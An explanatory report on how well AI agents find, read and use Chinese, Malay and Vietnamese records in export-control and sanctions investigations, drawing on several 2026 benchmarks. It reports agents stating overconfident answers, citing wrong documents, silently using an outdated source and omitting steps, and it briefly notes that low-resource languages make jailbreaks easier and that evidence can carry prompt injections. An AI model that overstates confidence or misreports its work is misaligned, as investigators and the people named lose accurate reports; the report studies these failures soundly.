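# How reliable AI agents are with non-English sources in high-stakes investigations

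## What an investigating agent does with sources in other languages

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as web search, databases and files. Agents now search, read and connect records for sanctions screening, export-control enforcement and journalism, where an error can implicate an innocent person or clear a guilty one. Much of the evidence in that work is in Chinese, Malay, Vietnamese and other languages, but most tests of agents are in English. A system's cross-lingual gap is the difference between its result in English and its result on the same tasks in another language.

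C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates conflict and security issues, published an example of such work about Nvidia's advanced AI chips on September 9, 2026. Since 2022 the United States has required an export licence for the most powerful chips, and by default it refuses licences for China. C4ADS used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to look for the routes by which the chips probably still reach China. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of the chips, worth US$1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about US$13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Finally, it examined the owners of Megaspeed International, which Bloomberg and The New York Times have reported to be Southeast Asia's largest importer of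 Nvidia hardware.

Findings like these require linking documents that don't mention one another. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from the same investigation, includes a purchase of four Nvidia A100s, a chip the US has restricted since October 2022. A state-owned communications institute bought them from Unigroup Guoxin. Corporate records tie Unigroup Guoxin to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked conglomerate, and C4ADS also established that the supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Without those checks, the contract would have looked like an order of four cards for a "communications management platform".

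C4ADS does not list the languages of its records. The contracts are Chinese government documents, and trade or company records from the countries along the route could be in Vietnamese, Malay or English. C4ADS does not mention using AI, so its findings are not evidence about agents. They do illustrate reasonably well the work an agent would take on. For an earlier investigation with The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents, a volume that explains the appeal of giving this work to an agent.

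### Five steps, and who pays for a mistake

An investigating agent searches for documents, reads them, matches the names in them, judges how certain the result is, and reports it. A mistake at any of these steps can lead it to accuse someone of a violation they had no part in, or to miss a real connection. Accusations in this field are serious. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to route servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). The cofounder has pleaded not guilty.

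A search can fail simply because the agent looks in the wrong language. For another C4ADS investigation, *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026) searched about 420,000 projects approved by authorities in China's Uyghur region for those that mentioned data centres (数据中心). An agent that searched only for the English phrase would probably have found very few of them, and might have reported that there were none. Agents do make this kind of mistake. In *CocoonBench* (2026), a test of multilingual search, the ten systems often failed to complete the sequence of languages that a question required. Usually the agent then misses a link, which harms whoever the export control or sanction exists to protect. But if it overlooks an export licence or a cancelled order, the mistake harms the suspect.

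A small misreading can lead an agent to a false finding. C4ADS's fact sheet includes a request by Shanghai Maritime University for two A800 data-centre chips and ten gaming cards, marked as a tender that the university had not yet awarded. In Chinese, the headings for an invitation to tender (招标公告) and for the announcement of a winning bid (中标公告) differ by one character. An agent that confuses them reports the request as a purchase and falsely accuses the university. Skimming can make an agent miss real purchases. C4ADS points out that restricted chips often sit inside large orders that cover many products and vendors, and an agent that reads only the top of an equipment list will miss them.

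The agent also has to decide which records refer to the same person, company or ship, a task called entity resolution. A contract may give a company's name in Chinese characters while a customs record gives it in Latin letters, in any of several spellings. If the agent merges two people whose names look identical in Latin letters, it can implicate someone who has nothing to do with the case. If it fails to link two records of the same owner, the owner stays hidden.

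Judging how confident to be is hard because so much of the evidence is only suggestive. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. That gap is a good reason to suspect smuggling, though customs services also differ in how they classify and value goods. An agent that treats the gap as proof against a particular Malaysian exporter is accusing a firm based on a national total, which isn't evidence about any one firm. Investigators need the agent to be calibrated, meaning that the confidence it states matches how often it is right.

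Qualifications are the easiest thing for an agent to lose when it writes its report. C4ADS writes that Megaspeed's owners "may have ties" to China. Kondi adds a disclaimer that naming a company does not imply that it broke any law, and warns readers not to extrapolate from the case studies. An agent that condenses such material into a paragraph for a compliance officer can drop all of these qualifications and so harm the company it names. An English-speaking officer might catch the omission by checking an English source, but probably couldn't check a Chinese one.

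False accusations are also more likely to be noticed than missed links. A firm that finds itself wrongly listed will complain, but a shipment that nobody found prompts no complaint. An organisation that judges its agent by the complaints it receives will therefore overlook missed links. C4ADS acknowledges a similar gap in its own work. It thinks its figures almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, because it counted only those that the available records mention explicitly.

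### Where another language can enter

An agent can encounter a language other than English in the user's request, in its tools and instructions (tool descriptions, rules and error messages), or in the evidence it retrieves. If an investigator asks in English about Vietnamese company filings, and the agent's tools and instructions are in English, only the evidence is in Vietnamese. Test results can be hard to interpret because a single score for "Vietnamese" may cover any combination of the three.

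*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform when different parts of a task are in another language. It took customer-service tasks from an English benchmark, in which an agent has to help a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telephone company, and translated them into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. This made it a parallel benchmark, with the same tasks in every language, so researchers can compare scores task by task. The average success rate of a single attempt was 0.62 with everything in English, 0.61 when only the conversation was in another language, 0.55 when only the tool descriptions were, and 0.51 when everything was, including the policies and the database. (The figure for tool descriptions comes from two agents and the others from three, so the comparison is rough.) With everything translated, agents scored 0.58 in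 Mandarin and 0.52 in Vietnamese. Malay is absent because the team had too few native speakers to review the translations.

The small effect of the conversation's language offers little reassurance to an English-speaking investigator, whose conversation is already in English. The benchmark lacks the setting that would fit this case (English request, English tools, foreign records), because Nguyen and colleagues translated the database only together with everything else. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) tested Chinese on an earlier version of the same benchmark, varying the simulated customer's language separately from the language of the agent's rules, tool descriptions and error messages, but leaving the database untranslated. The customer's language made no clear difference to overall success. Fewer runs broke down partway when the agent's own documents were in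 Chinese, but the language effect reversed in a second task domain. So there seems to be no fixed penalty for a language that one could subtract from an English score, and neither study isolates the effect of foreign-language evidence.

Both studies also use service tasks, which are tidier than investigations. The agents Nguyen and colleagues tested (GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5) are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The differences between settings are more informative than the absolute scores.

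The gap between languages also depends on how success is counted. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass@1, the measure used in the figures above, is the average success rate of a single attempt, and all-runs success is the share of tasks that the agent solves in every one of several attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues counted an airline task as solvable if any of nine runs succeeded (three agents, three tries each), Chinese came out ahead of English, 96% to 92%. All-runs success over three attempts was far lower, and their averages imply roughly 41% of tasks in English and 32% with everything translated. Pass@k is a reasonable measure for leads that a person will check anyway, but all-runs success is more relevant to someone who will run the agent once and act on the answer.

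The separation between request, tools and evidence can also fail during a run, because a foreign document may lead the agent to work in the document's language. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested an extreme version of this by having seven agents with different roles, such as lawyer and economist, answer exam questions together. Accuracy was 75.0% when all of them worked in English and 67.5% when the experimenters pushed each into a different language, from a list that included Mandarin, Greek, isiZulu and Quechua. Few investigations involve that mixture, and the design doesn't separate the effects of poor comprehension from those of poor coordination. Evidence can also contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a document or web page that an agent may wrongly obey.

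### Why results differ between languages

Mukherjee and colleagues trace the gap to how models learn languages. Developers train models on enormous and very uneven collections of web text, and competence in most languages is a by-product. Researchers therefore often rank languages as high-, medium- or low-resource, roughly by how much text exists to train models on. Chinese ranks high, and Malay and Vietnamese are usually in the middle, but the labels are loose. The title of *SEATauBench*, for example, calls its Southeast Asian languages low-resource.

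Each language's share of the web depends on which sites are counted. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts Chinese at 19.04% of all web pages, close to English at 20.08%, and Vietnamese at 0.95%. Among the million most visited sites, the Chinese share drops to 2.77%, while Vietnamese stays near 1%. For Malay, the best indication comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists Malay among the languages that each make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl's pages. That count excludes Indonesian, which is so similar to Malay that a model's knowledge of Indonesian probably helps it with Malay.

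The uneven amount of text available in different languages also affects how models split text into tokens, which are often fragments of words. A language that was scarce in the text developers used to choose the tokens tends to need more of them per sentence. The extra tokens cost money and leave less room for other documents. Token boundaries can also cut across the parts of a word that carry its meaning. This matters in Malay, where the prefix can show whether a verb's subject is the importer (*mengimport*, "to import") or the goods (*diimport*, "imported").

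Scripts and name forms add difficulties of their own, and here the three languages have little in common.

| | Chinese | Malay | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Characters | Mostly Latin letters | Latin letters with marks for tones and vowels |
| Word boundaries | No spaces between words | Spaces between words | Spaces between syllables, so one word may look like two |
| Personal names | Family name first; several systems for writing it in Latin letters | Usually a given name and the father's name, with no family name | Family name first; a few family names cover most people |

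An unfamiliar script can't fully explain why agents do worse in some languages. In the fully translated version of *SEATauBench*, scores were higher in Chinese than in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Filipino, which all use Latin letters. Thai, which has its own script, had the lowest score, 0.45. The amount of training text seems to explain the scores better, at least for Chinese. For Malay, the only indication is the Indonesian score of 0.51.

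The remaining cause is safety training, which developers do mostly in English. Mukherjee and colleagues cite 2024 studies in which models gave more unsafe responses to prompts in other languages and low-resource languages made jailbreaks easier. A jailbreak is a request worded to get help that a model's safeguards should refuse. If the risk depends on the volume of text in a language, Malay should be the most exposed of the three languages and Chinese the least, but that is an inference from the amount of text on the web and needs testing before anyone relies on it.

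Models rarely decline tasks in languages they handle poorly, which makes these problems more harmful. Mukherjee and colleagues gave five leading models stories, conversations, translations and programming tasks in 203 languages, and explicitly allowed them to refuse. The models typically went ahead more than 94% of the time, but were right much less often. Asking a model beforehand which languages it can handle is not much use either, because the answer can change with the wording of the question. Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from 1 to 183 languages depending on how it was asked.

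## Finding evidence that is not in English

When an agent's search misses a document, every later step proceeds without it. Like other missed links, the omission tends to go unnoticed because the agent can still write a fluent report.

The most careful measurement of this stage is in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). It builds on BrowseComp-Plus, an English benchmark of 830 hard questions with short answers, in which agents search a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. People have checked which documents support each answer, and the collection also contains distractors, which look relevant but don't hold the answer. Lu and colleagues kept the questions and answers in English and used GPT-5.4 to translate the 5,040 supporting documents so that they were spread over 12 languages. Eight are high-resource (Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese,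 Korean, Portuguese and Spanish) and four are low-resource (Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu). Malay and Vietnamese are not included. The resulting benchmark, Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus, comes close to the situation of an English-speaking investigator with foreign records, which the service tasks in the previous section did not reproduce.

The benchmark has two versions. In one, all the documents for a question are in the same language. In the other, they are spread randomly across languages, so a single question may need evidence in several.

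Lu and colleagues also varied the search tool, using BM25 and four embedding retrievers. BM25 is a keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, but an English query and a Chinese document share almost no words. An embedding retriever is a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, ideally whatever their language. The agents were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

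Even with the strongest retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, every agent performed much worse when the documents were in other languages. The table gives percentages first for the original English documents, then for the version with one language per question.

| Agent | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Calibration error | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9 → 11.9 | 42.9 → 24.0 | 34.6 → 42.6 | 66.3 → 42.6 |
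| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 → 15.2 | 48.2 → 28.9 | 42.5 → 57.5 | 50.9 → 26.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6 → 18.0 | 43.1 → 26.7 | 36.2 → 45.9 | 72.4 → 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 → 42.3 | 72.8 → 53.8 | 11.9 → 19.4 | 85.8 → 70.8 |

Evidence recall is the share of supporting documents that the agent's searches turned up. Results were much the same when the documents were spread over many languages, except that DeepSeek-V4-Pro did somewhat better (48.8% accuracy), perhaps because a document in an easier language can provide a clue to the others. The agents also searched more when the evidence was not in English. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from about 29 searches per question to 35 but still found less of the evidence.

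GPT-OSS-120B was right only 15% of the time, and its stated confidence could not have been far below that, so most of its 57-point calibration error must be overconfidence. The agent missed most of the evidence, yet its stated confidence remained too high.

Agents cited sources in fewer answers (74% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, down from 88%), and fewer of the documents they cited were the right ones. Lu and colleagues looked at the 248 questions on which GPT-OSS-120B had cited only wrong documents. In 164 of them, its searches had never returned a right document, and it had cited English distractors that seemed relevant. In the other 84, it had retrieved a right document but cited something else. The first kind of error is particularly awkward for an investigation because an English-speaking reviewer can open an English citation and may find it reassuring.

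Keyword search with BM25 did far worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 45% to 17%, and the other three agents ended between 3% and 5%. One of the embedding retrievers, Multilingual-E5-Large, was about as bad as BM25, so a product described as "multilingual" won't necessarily work well across languages.

The keyword results also differ by script. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's BM25 searches found 22% of the German evidence and 19% of the French, but 3% of the Chinese and less than 1% of the Korean. Names probably explain much of the difference. Under the translation instructions, proper nouns were to follow target-language conventions, so most personal names stay recognisable in German but are written in characters in Chinese. If so, an English keyword search should miss fewer documents in Malay and Vietnamese, which use Latin letters, than in Chinese.

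### Failing to find and failing to use

An agent can answer wrongly because it didn't find the right document or because it misread it. To distinguish the two, Lu and colleagues ran an oracle condition, in which they skipped the search and gave every agent except DeepSeek-V4-Pro all the supporting documents. Any errors that remain must come from how the agent uses the evidence.

The three agents answered 90% to 95% of questions correctly when given the documents in English. When the documents were in other languages, with one language per question, accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points, to 78% for GPT-OSS-20B, 85% for GPT-OSS-120B and 89% for Qwen3.6. When the agents had to find those non-English documents themselves, they scored 12% to 18%, so search is a far larger problem than reading.

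The results by language make the point more sharply. The last column is the oracle condition, and all figures are percentages.

| Language of the evidence | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: accuracy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: evidence recall | Qwen3.6: accuracy | Qwen3.6: accuracy with documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.4 | 75.4 | 42.9 | 92.9 |
| German | 58.0 | 70.5 | 27.5 | 94.2 |
| Portuguese | 56.5 | 60.5 | 23.2 | 95.7 |
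| Chinese | 51.4 | 56.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 |
| French | 50.7 | 58.6 | 26.1 | 97.1 |
| Spanish | 42.0 | 63.8 | 21.7 | 89.9 |
| Korean | 42.0 | 47.0 | 10.1 | 85.5 |
| Swahili | 34.8 | 51.3 | 17.4 | 89.9 |
| Wolof | 31.9 | 42.7 | 14.5 | 87.0 |
| Yoruba | 24.6 | 44.2 | 7.2 | 94.2 |
| Zulu | 23.2 | 34.4 | 4.3 | 78.3 |
| Japanese | 20.3 | 40.1 | 4.3 | 73.9 |

Each row is based on about 70 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. Because of this margin, and because each row uses different questions, small differences between languages are not meaningful.

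The difficulty of finding non-English evidence is clearest for Chinese. When given the documents, Qwen3.6 did almost as well with Chinese evidence as with English. When it had to search for them, it correctly answered 16% of the questions with Chinese evidence and 43% of those with English. The two OpenAI models were less accurate in Chinese than in English even when given the documents (77% and 80%, against 93% and 91%), but they too lost most of their accuracy when they had to search.

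The same holds for the low-resource languages. With search, Qwen3.6 averaged 18% on the high-resource languages and 11% on the low-resource ones. With the documents supplied, it averaged 90% and 87%. A shortage of training text seems to hurt the agent mainly when it searches for documents, not when it reads them. But the shortage can't fully explain the results, because Japanese has plenty of training text and still came last or joint last in three of the four columns.

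Lu and colleagues supplied the documents and also translated the question and instructions into the language of the evidence. Accuracy fell by another 5 to 6 points for both GPT-OSS models. An investigator is probably better off leaving the instructions in English, even if the search terms should be in Chinese.

More reasoning effort improves accuracy but requires many more searches. On its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-20B made about 2 searches per question and got 5% right when the evidence was not in English. On its highest setting, it made about 29 searches and got 15% right, the same score it had reached on English documents with 2 searches. Attaching the agent's current reasoning to each query gave the retriever more context than a few keywords, and raised accuracy from 11.9% to 14.6% with no extra searches.

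These figures come from one run per configuration, and none of the agents is among the strongest of late 2026. The evidence is also tidier than real evidence. Expert reviewers rated the translations above 4 out of 5 in every language, but the documents are translated English web pages, so they lack the abbreviations, stamps and official phrasing of a Vietnamese customs form. In the oracle condition, the agent also receives only relevant documents, which doesn't happen in a real investigation.

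### Questions written in the language itself

*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, used no translation. Native or highly proficient speakers of 13 languages wrote 423 questions from sources in those languages, and agents had to answer them on the live web. The writers aimed for obscure facts that take several linked clues to find. About 64% of the questions need evidence that isn't plain text, such as a video, a map or a scanned page. To make sure the questions required a search, the team gave 500 candidates to seven models without internet access and removed 77 that the models could answer or guess.

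Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, using its built-in search, scored highest at 31.7%. All five models tested with their built-in search failed to answer the same 58% of the questions. Their developers have since released newer models, so these scores probably understate what the best agents can do now.

The 13 languages include Chinese, Vietnamese and Indonesian, but not Malay. Aji and colleagues ran several models twice, once with the provider's own search and once with Exa, a commercial search service for AI systems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

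| Language (questions) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, own search | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Exa | GPT-5.6 Sol, own search | GPT-5.6 Sol, Exa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (34) | 41.2 | 41.2 | 23.5 | 29.4 |
| Vietnamese (25) | 60.0 | 64.0 | 28.0 | 60.0 |
| Indonesian (39) | 23.1 | 10.3 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| All 13 languages (423) | 31.7 | 22.2 | 19.1 | 26.7 |

The questions and their difficulty differ from language to language, so higher scores in Vietnamese than in Chinese don't show that agents search better in Vietnamese. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, scored lowest in German (13%), which is unlikely to be its weakest language. The benchmark also has no English questions, so it can't measure the gap between English and other languages.

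Comparisons within a row are safer because the questions stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 7 of the 25 Vietnamese questions with its own search and 15 with Exa. Gemini 3.7 Flash got fewer than half as many Indonesian questions right after the same switch. An organisation that picks a model for its language ability and accepts whatever search tool comes with it may be focusing on the wrong component.

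BrowseComp-ZH, from April 2025, is an earlier test of browsing in Chinese. Its questions, evidence and answers are all in Chinese, so a high score indicates that an agent can search the Chinese web when asked in Chinese, but not whether it would do so for an English question. The Chinese questions in HyperBrowseComp have the same limitation, and the best configuration scores only 41% on them.

Aji and colleagues also gave 30 of their questions to students who were native speakers of Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese and could browse but not use AI. The students answered 15 correctly, with a median time of 55 minutes per attempt, and Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 13. In Indonesian, the students answered 6 of 10 correctly and the model 3, while in Vietnamese the students answered 6 of 10 and the model 7. Both answered 8 of the same questions correctly, so together they solved 20 of the 30. The sample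 is tiny, but it suggests that native speakers can help by searching independently as well as by checking the agent's findings, because they find things the agent misses.

### Pages the agent does not reach

AI agents have more trouble with the kinds of documents investigators want than with ordinary web pages. On questions that Aji and colleagues labelled as needing a PDF, a book or text recognition, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 29%, against 44% on questions that needed only web pages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14% and 29%. The label covers PDFs with selectable text as well as scans, and scores on scans alone may well be lower. If a contract exists only as an image and nobody has run text recognition on it, searching for its words won't find it in any language.

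Sometimes the agent doesn't search at all. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit run with the Iranian fact-checkers Factnameh in August 2026, put political questions about Iran to several models with web search on. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched on 21% of the Persian prompts and 54% of the same prompts in English, and answered the rest from its training data. The audit covers one topic on one day, and other systems behaved differently. Kimi K2.6 searched for 84 of its 96 answers, but its interface didn't disclose the addresses of the pages it used, so outsiders couldn't check them.

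The audit is a second version because the first misidentified the search engine used with two of the models. Gazzetta, which was studying hidden search infrastructure, had sent its prompts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and had described how DeepSeek and Mistral selected Persian sources. It later discovered that for those two models OpenRouter had silently substituted Exa's index.

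Some sources can also be opened only from certain countries, or only with an account or payment. Gazzetta found 23 citations to a repository of Iranian governance documents that blocks foreign IP addresses, so a reviewer abroad couldn't open the source behind the claim. Conversely, a registry that opens normally for a colleague in the country may block an agent running on an American server. The effect of login walls and fees is harder to assess because Aji and colleagues excluded every source that required payment or an account. Their scores therefore describe performance on the open web, and investigators who depend on a paid company register should expect worse results.

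In *Three AI Agents, Two Countries, and One Very Uneven World Wide Web*, Pakzad (2026) tested three agents on a task close to real records work. The World Bank's database of how countries run public procurement has many missing or old entries. Pakzad asked Meta's Muse, Anthropic's Claude Cowork (running Opus 5.5) and OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol to find the gaps and fill them from official sources. Pakzad made the request in English for the United States and in Persian for Iran.

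Claude asked for permission to fetch pages nine times for each country. The requests for the United States were all for .gov sites, while those for Iran were mainly for .ir sites, along with Persian Wikipedia. A .gov address identifies a government body but a .ir address doesn't, so someone who can't read Persian would have approved those requests with little idea of what they were approving. Pakzad, a native speaker, approved them all. GPT asked once, at the start, and offered to allow all relevant sites. After that, nothing prompted the user to check which sites it visited.

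Claude couldn't load the World Bank's live country profiles because the site builds its pages with JavaScript and Claude's own network restrictions blocked the underlying data file. It stopped and asked whether Pakzad wanted to upload the page. Pakzad skipped the question, and Claude used another World Bank source with data from 2018, although the live profile was from 2022, so it was correcting a different starting point from the other two agents. This happened for both countries, so language wasn't the cause. Any investigation still runs the risk that an agent can't open the current record, uses an older substitute, and produces a spreadsheet that looks complete. Pakzad's trial was a single task with one user, so it can't establish how often agents do this.

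### What an investigator can change

Search terms are the easiest thing to fix. The agent should search in the language of the records as well as in English, using terms that a speaker of the language has checked. For data centres, these include *pusat data* in Malay, *trung tâm dữ liệu* in Vietnamese and the Chinese term that Kondi used. None of these studies isolates how much local-language queries help, but official databases often offer only keyword search, and English queries retrieved little from Chinese text in the BM25 results. It makes sense to put the terms in the agent's instructions, because an agent left to choose may search only in English or skip a language it needs, as agents often did in *CocoonBench*.

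An agent should search for a company's registered name in the original script and for each Latin-letter spelling that a customs form or a foreign newspaper might use. It should take the original name from a document where possible, because translating an English company name back into Chinese may produce a plausible name that no company has registered.

The investigator should also name the registries. An instruction to "check the company records" lets the agent rely on whatever a general search engine returns, which may be an English business directory or, for contested subjects, a propaganda outlet. If the instruction names China's National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, the Companies Commission of Malaysia or Vietnam's National Business Registration Portal, the investigator can check afterwards whether the agent consulted it. If the agent can't get in, a colleague with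 access can download the record for it. The oracle results suggest that supplying documents is one of the most valuable things a person can do, since the agents were far better at using foreign documents than at finding them.

Searches on important questions are worth repeating, preferably with a second search tool. When Gazzetta ran identical prompts twice with the models' own search, only 13% to 31% of the cited domains overlapped. With Exa's index the overlap was 78% to 88%, but repeating a search won't find a document that is missing from the index.

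The software that runs the agent should log all of this from the actual tool calls, since an agent's own account of its work may leave out a failed search or a substituted source. For each search, the log should record the exact query, the language, the database or search engine, the date and the number of results. It should also list the pages that the agent tried and failed to open. If a search tool hides its queries or sources, as Kimi's did, the log will be incomplete, which is a good reason to choose another tool for this work.

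The log matters most when the agent finds nothing. "No record of a sale" may mean that the agent searched the right registry in Chinese and got no results, that it could not connect to the registry, or that it searched only in English. Only the first is evidence about the company, and it applies only to the terms searched, the database used and the day of the search.

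## Reading the sources and completing the task

Tests by Lu and colleagues showed that agents read foreign-language documents fairly well once they have them. But the questions had short answers, and an agent that was given the documents only had to read and reply. Investigators usually need more. The agent may have to go through a company's filings, keep the ones that meet several conditions, enter them in a table and point out what the records leave unclear. It can read every page correctly and still skip one of those steps.

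The best evidence on longer tasks comes from errands, such as managing someone's phone, booking a trip or handling a customer's complaint. These are very different from sanctions work, but they show how much of its competence an agent keeps when the text it works with isn't in English.

### How much success falls

In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages, including Mandarin and Indonesian. They adapted GAIA2, an English benchmark in which an agent manages an invented person's simulated phone, with emails, contacts, a calendar and other apps. In one task, the agent has to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email the broker. The team machine-translated the requests and phone data but left the tool descriptions in English. To pass, the agent has to take the same actions as a reference solution,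 and a model judge checks any text the agent writes.

The tasks are of four kinds, with 160 of each. In search tasks, the agent must find a fact in the phone's data. In execution tasks, it must carry out a series of actions, and in adaptability tasks, it must change its plan when something new happens partway through. In ambiguity tasks, the request doesn't quite fit the data, or fits it in more than one way, and the agent should notice this and ask for clarification.

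Every agent did worse outside English. The gap in pass@3 ranged from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had read Chinese documents so well in Lu and colleagues' study. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the seven, fell from 82.7% to 73.6%. The share of tasks it solved in every run fell further, by 17.5 points, from about 57% to 40%. Outside English, it still usually found a solution within three attempts, but far less consistently.

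The table shows the four agents that did best outside English. The figures are percentages, averaged over the four kinds of task.

| Agent | Pass@3: English | Pass@3: Mandarin | Pass@3: Indonesian | All runs: English | All runs: Mandarin | All runs: Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 71 | 76 | 57 | 41 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | 54 | 61 | 37 | 25 | 28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66 | 53 | 53 | 30 | 21 | 20 |
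| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62 | 53 | 54 | 25 | 18 | 21 |

Each figure is based on 640 tasks, so the margin of error is roughly three to four points. Claude and GPT-5.4 did better in Indonesian than in Mandarin, although developers have far more Chinese text to train on. The Indonesian results are the better guide to Malay, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

An agent's score in the language of the records is a better reason to choose it than a small drop from its English score. In Mandarin, Gemini's all-runs success rate fell by about 7 points and Claude's by about 16, but Claude still succeeded more than twice as often as Gemini.

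*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does include Malay. It tests agents on 699 tasks from four existing benchmarks in 23 languages. The tasks cover bookings and deliveries, travel and shopping plans, customer service, and a mixed set that includes professional dialogue. The table gives the average success of a single attempt, then all-runs success over three attempts, both in percent.

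| Agent | High-resource (includes English and Chinese) | Medium-resource (includes Malay and Vietnamese) | Low-resource (includes Khmer, Lao and Tamil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 / 34.3 | 48.1 / 33.9 | 44.8 / 29.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 51.2 / 34.3 | 48.0 / 33.6 | 44.7 / 29.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 / 27.4 | 42.4 / 25.8 | 36.4 / 21.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.8 / 32.4 | 42.9 / 29.5 | 40.1 / 27.6 |
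| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 / 26.3 | 43.9 / 25.1 | 36.8 / 21.9 |

Kuang and colleagues report these scores by group rather than by language, so the Malay and Vietnamese results appear only as part of an eight-language average. That average could hide a serious weakness in one language. If Malay scored 16 points below the other seven, the group's average would drop by only 2 points.

Nguyen and colleagues report a score of 0.52 for Vietnamese on their fully translated customer-service tasks, compared with 0.62 for English. None of these benchmarks has a separate score for Malay.

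### Why the gaps differ

These results look inconsistent. On single attempts, the four agents in the first table lost 8 to 15 points in Mandarin, but the agents Nguyen and colleagues tested lost only 4 in Chinese. In BabelArena, agents scored only 1 to 4 points lower in medium-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

BabelArena's small differences are the easiest to explain. Its high-resource group combines English with Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Arabic, French and Spanish, so its baseline already includes some of the loss that the other tests measure. The tasks are also hard in every language. No agent averaged more than 43% on the bookings and deliveries, and if an agent already fails a task in English, failing it in Vietnamese shows no further loss. The booking and delivery tasks were also written in Chinese first, so the English version is a translation too.

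For Chinese, the software between the agent and the data probably matters a good deal. Nguyen and colleagues built a layer that converts the agent's input into the English values the database expects and then translates the reply, so an agent that enters a category in Chinese gets the right result. On the simulated phones, a name could appear in Chinese characters in one place and in Latin letters in another, and an agent that searched for the wrong form found nothing.

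The two studies also score agents differently. Nguyen and colleagues check whether the agent left the database in the right state at the end. Caciolai and colleagues also compare the agent's number of actions with the number in the reference solution. If an agent creates a calendar event but forgets a guest, then deletes the event and creates it again correctly, it would pass the check of the final state but fail the check of the number of actions.

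Caciolai and colleagues estimate that faults in the translated tasks account for about a third of Claude's gap. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) also attributes a substantial share of the gap to errors that the benchmarks introduce. Someone planning for Chinese could assume a gap of 4 to 15 points per attempt, based on these two tests, but the figure for a particular agent depends heavily on the tools around it.

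### Correct sums, missing steps

Caciolai and colleagues also found that, outside English, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi used slightly more of their tool calls to look things up and slightly fewer to make changes, such as saving an entry or sending a message. The share of calls that made changes fell from 32.1% to 29.9% for Claude and from 30.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5.4.

The extra reading didn't help much. GPT-5.4 made 22% more tool calls outside English, but the increase was no larger on tasks where it lost accuracy than on tasks where it kept its accuracy. Claude made slightly fewer calls than in English overall, and 11 fewer on average on tasks where it lost accuracy, which suggests that it stopped too early. An investigator therefore can't judge thoroughness from log length alone, though an unusually short run is a reason for suspicion.

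Outside English, the share of Claude's runs that failed for taking the wrong number of actions rose by 10.6 percentage points, and the share that failed for unsatisfactory text rose by 6.2. Failures on numerical checks, such as the number of emails retrieved, rose by only 0.04 points. The other two agents showed the same pattern, and GPT-5.4 did marginally better on the numerical checks outside English than in English.

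This result calls for caution because each failed run counts only under the first check it failed, so a run with the wrong number of actions may also have contained an uncounted wrong figure. Some of the "wrong" action counts also came from harmless corrections, like the recreated calendar event. Still, the result fits the other evidence that agents miss steps more readily than they make arithmetic errors.

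An omitted record is easy to miss in an investigation. Suppose the agent has to list every shipment by one exporter and give the total value. If it overlooks one of twelve shipments and adds up the other eleven correctly, a reviewer who checks the total against the list will find nothing wrong. It's better to count the matching records in the source separately and compare that number with the length of the agent's list.

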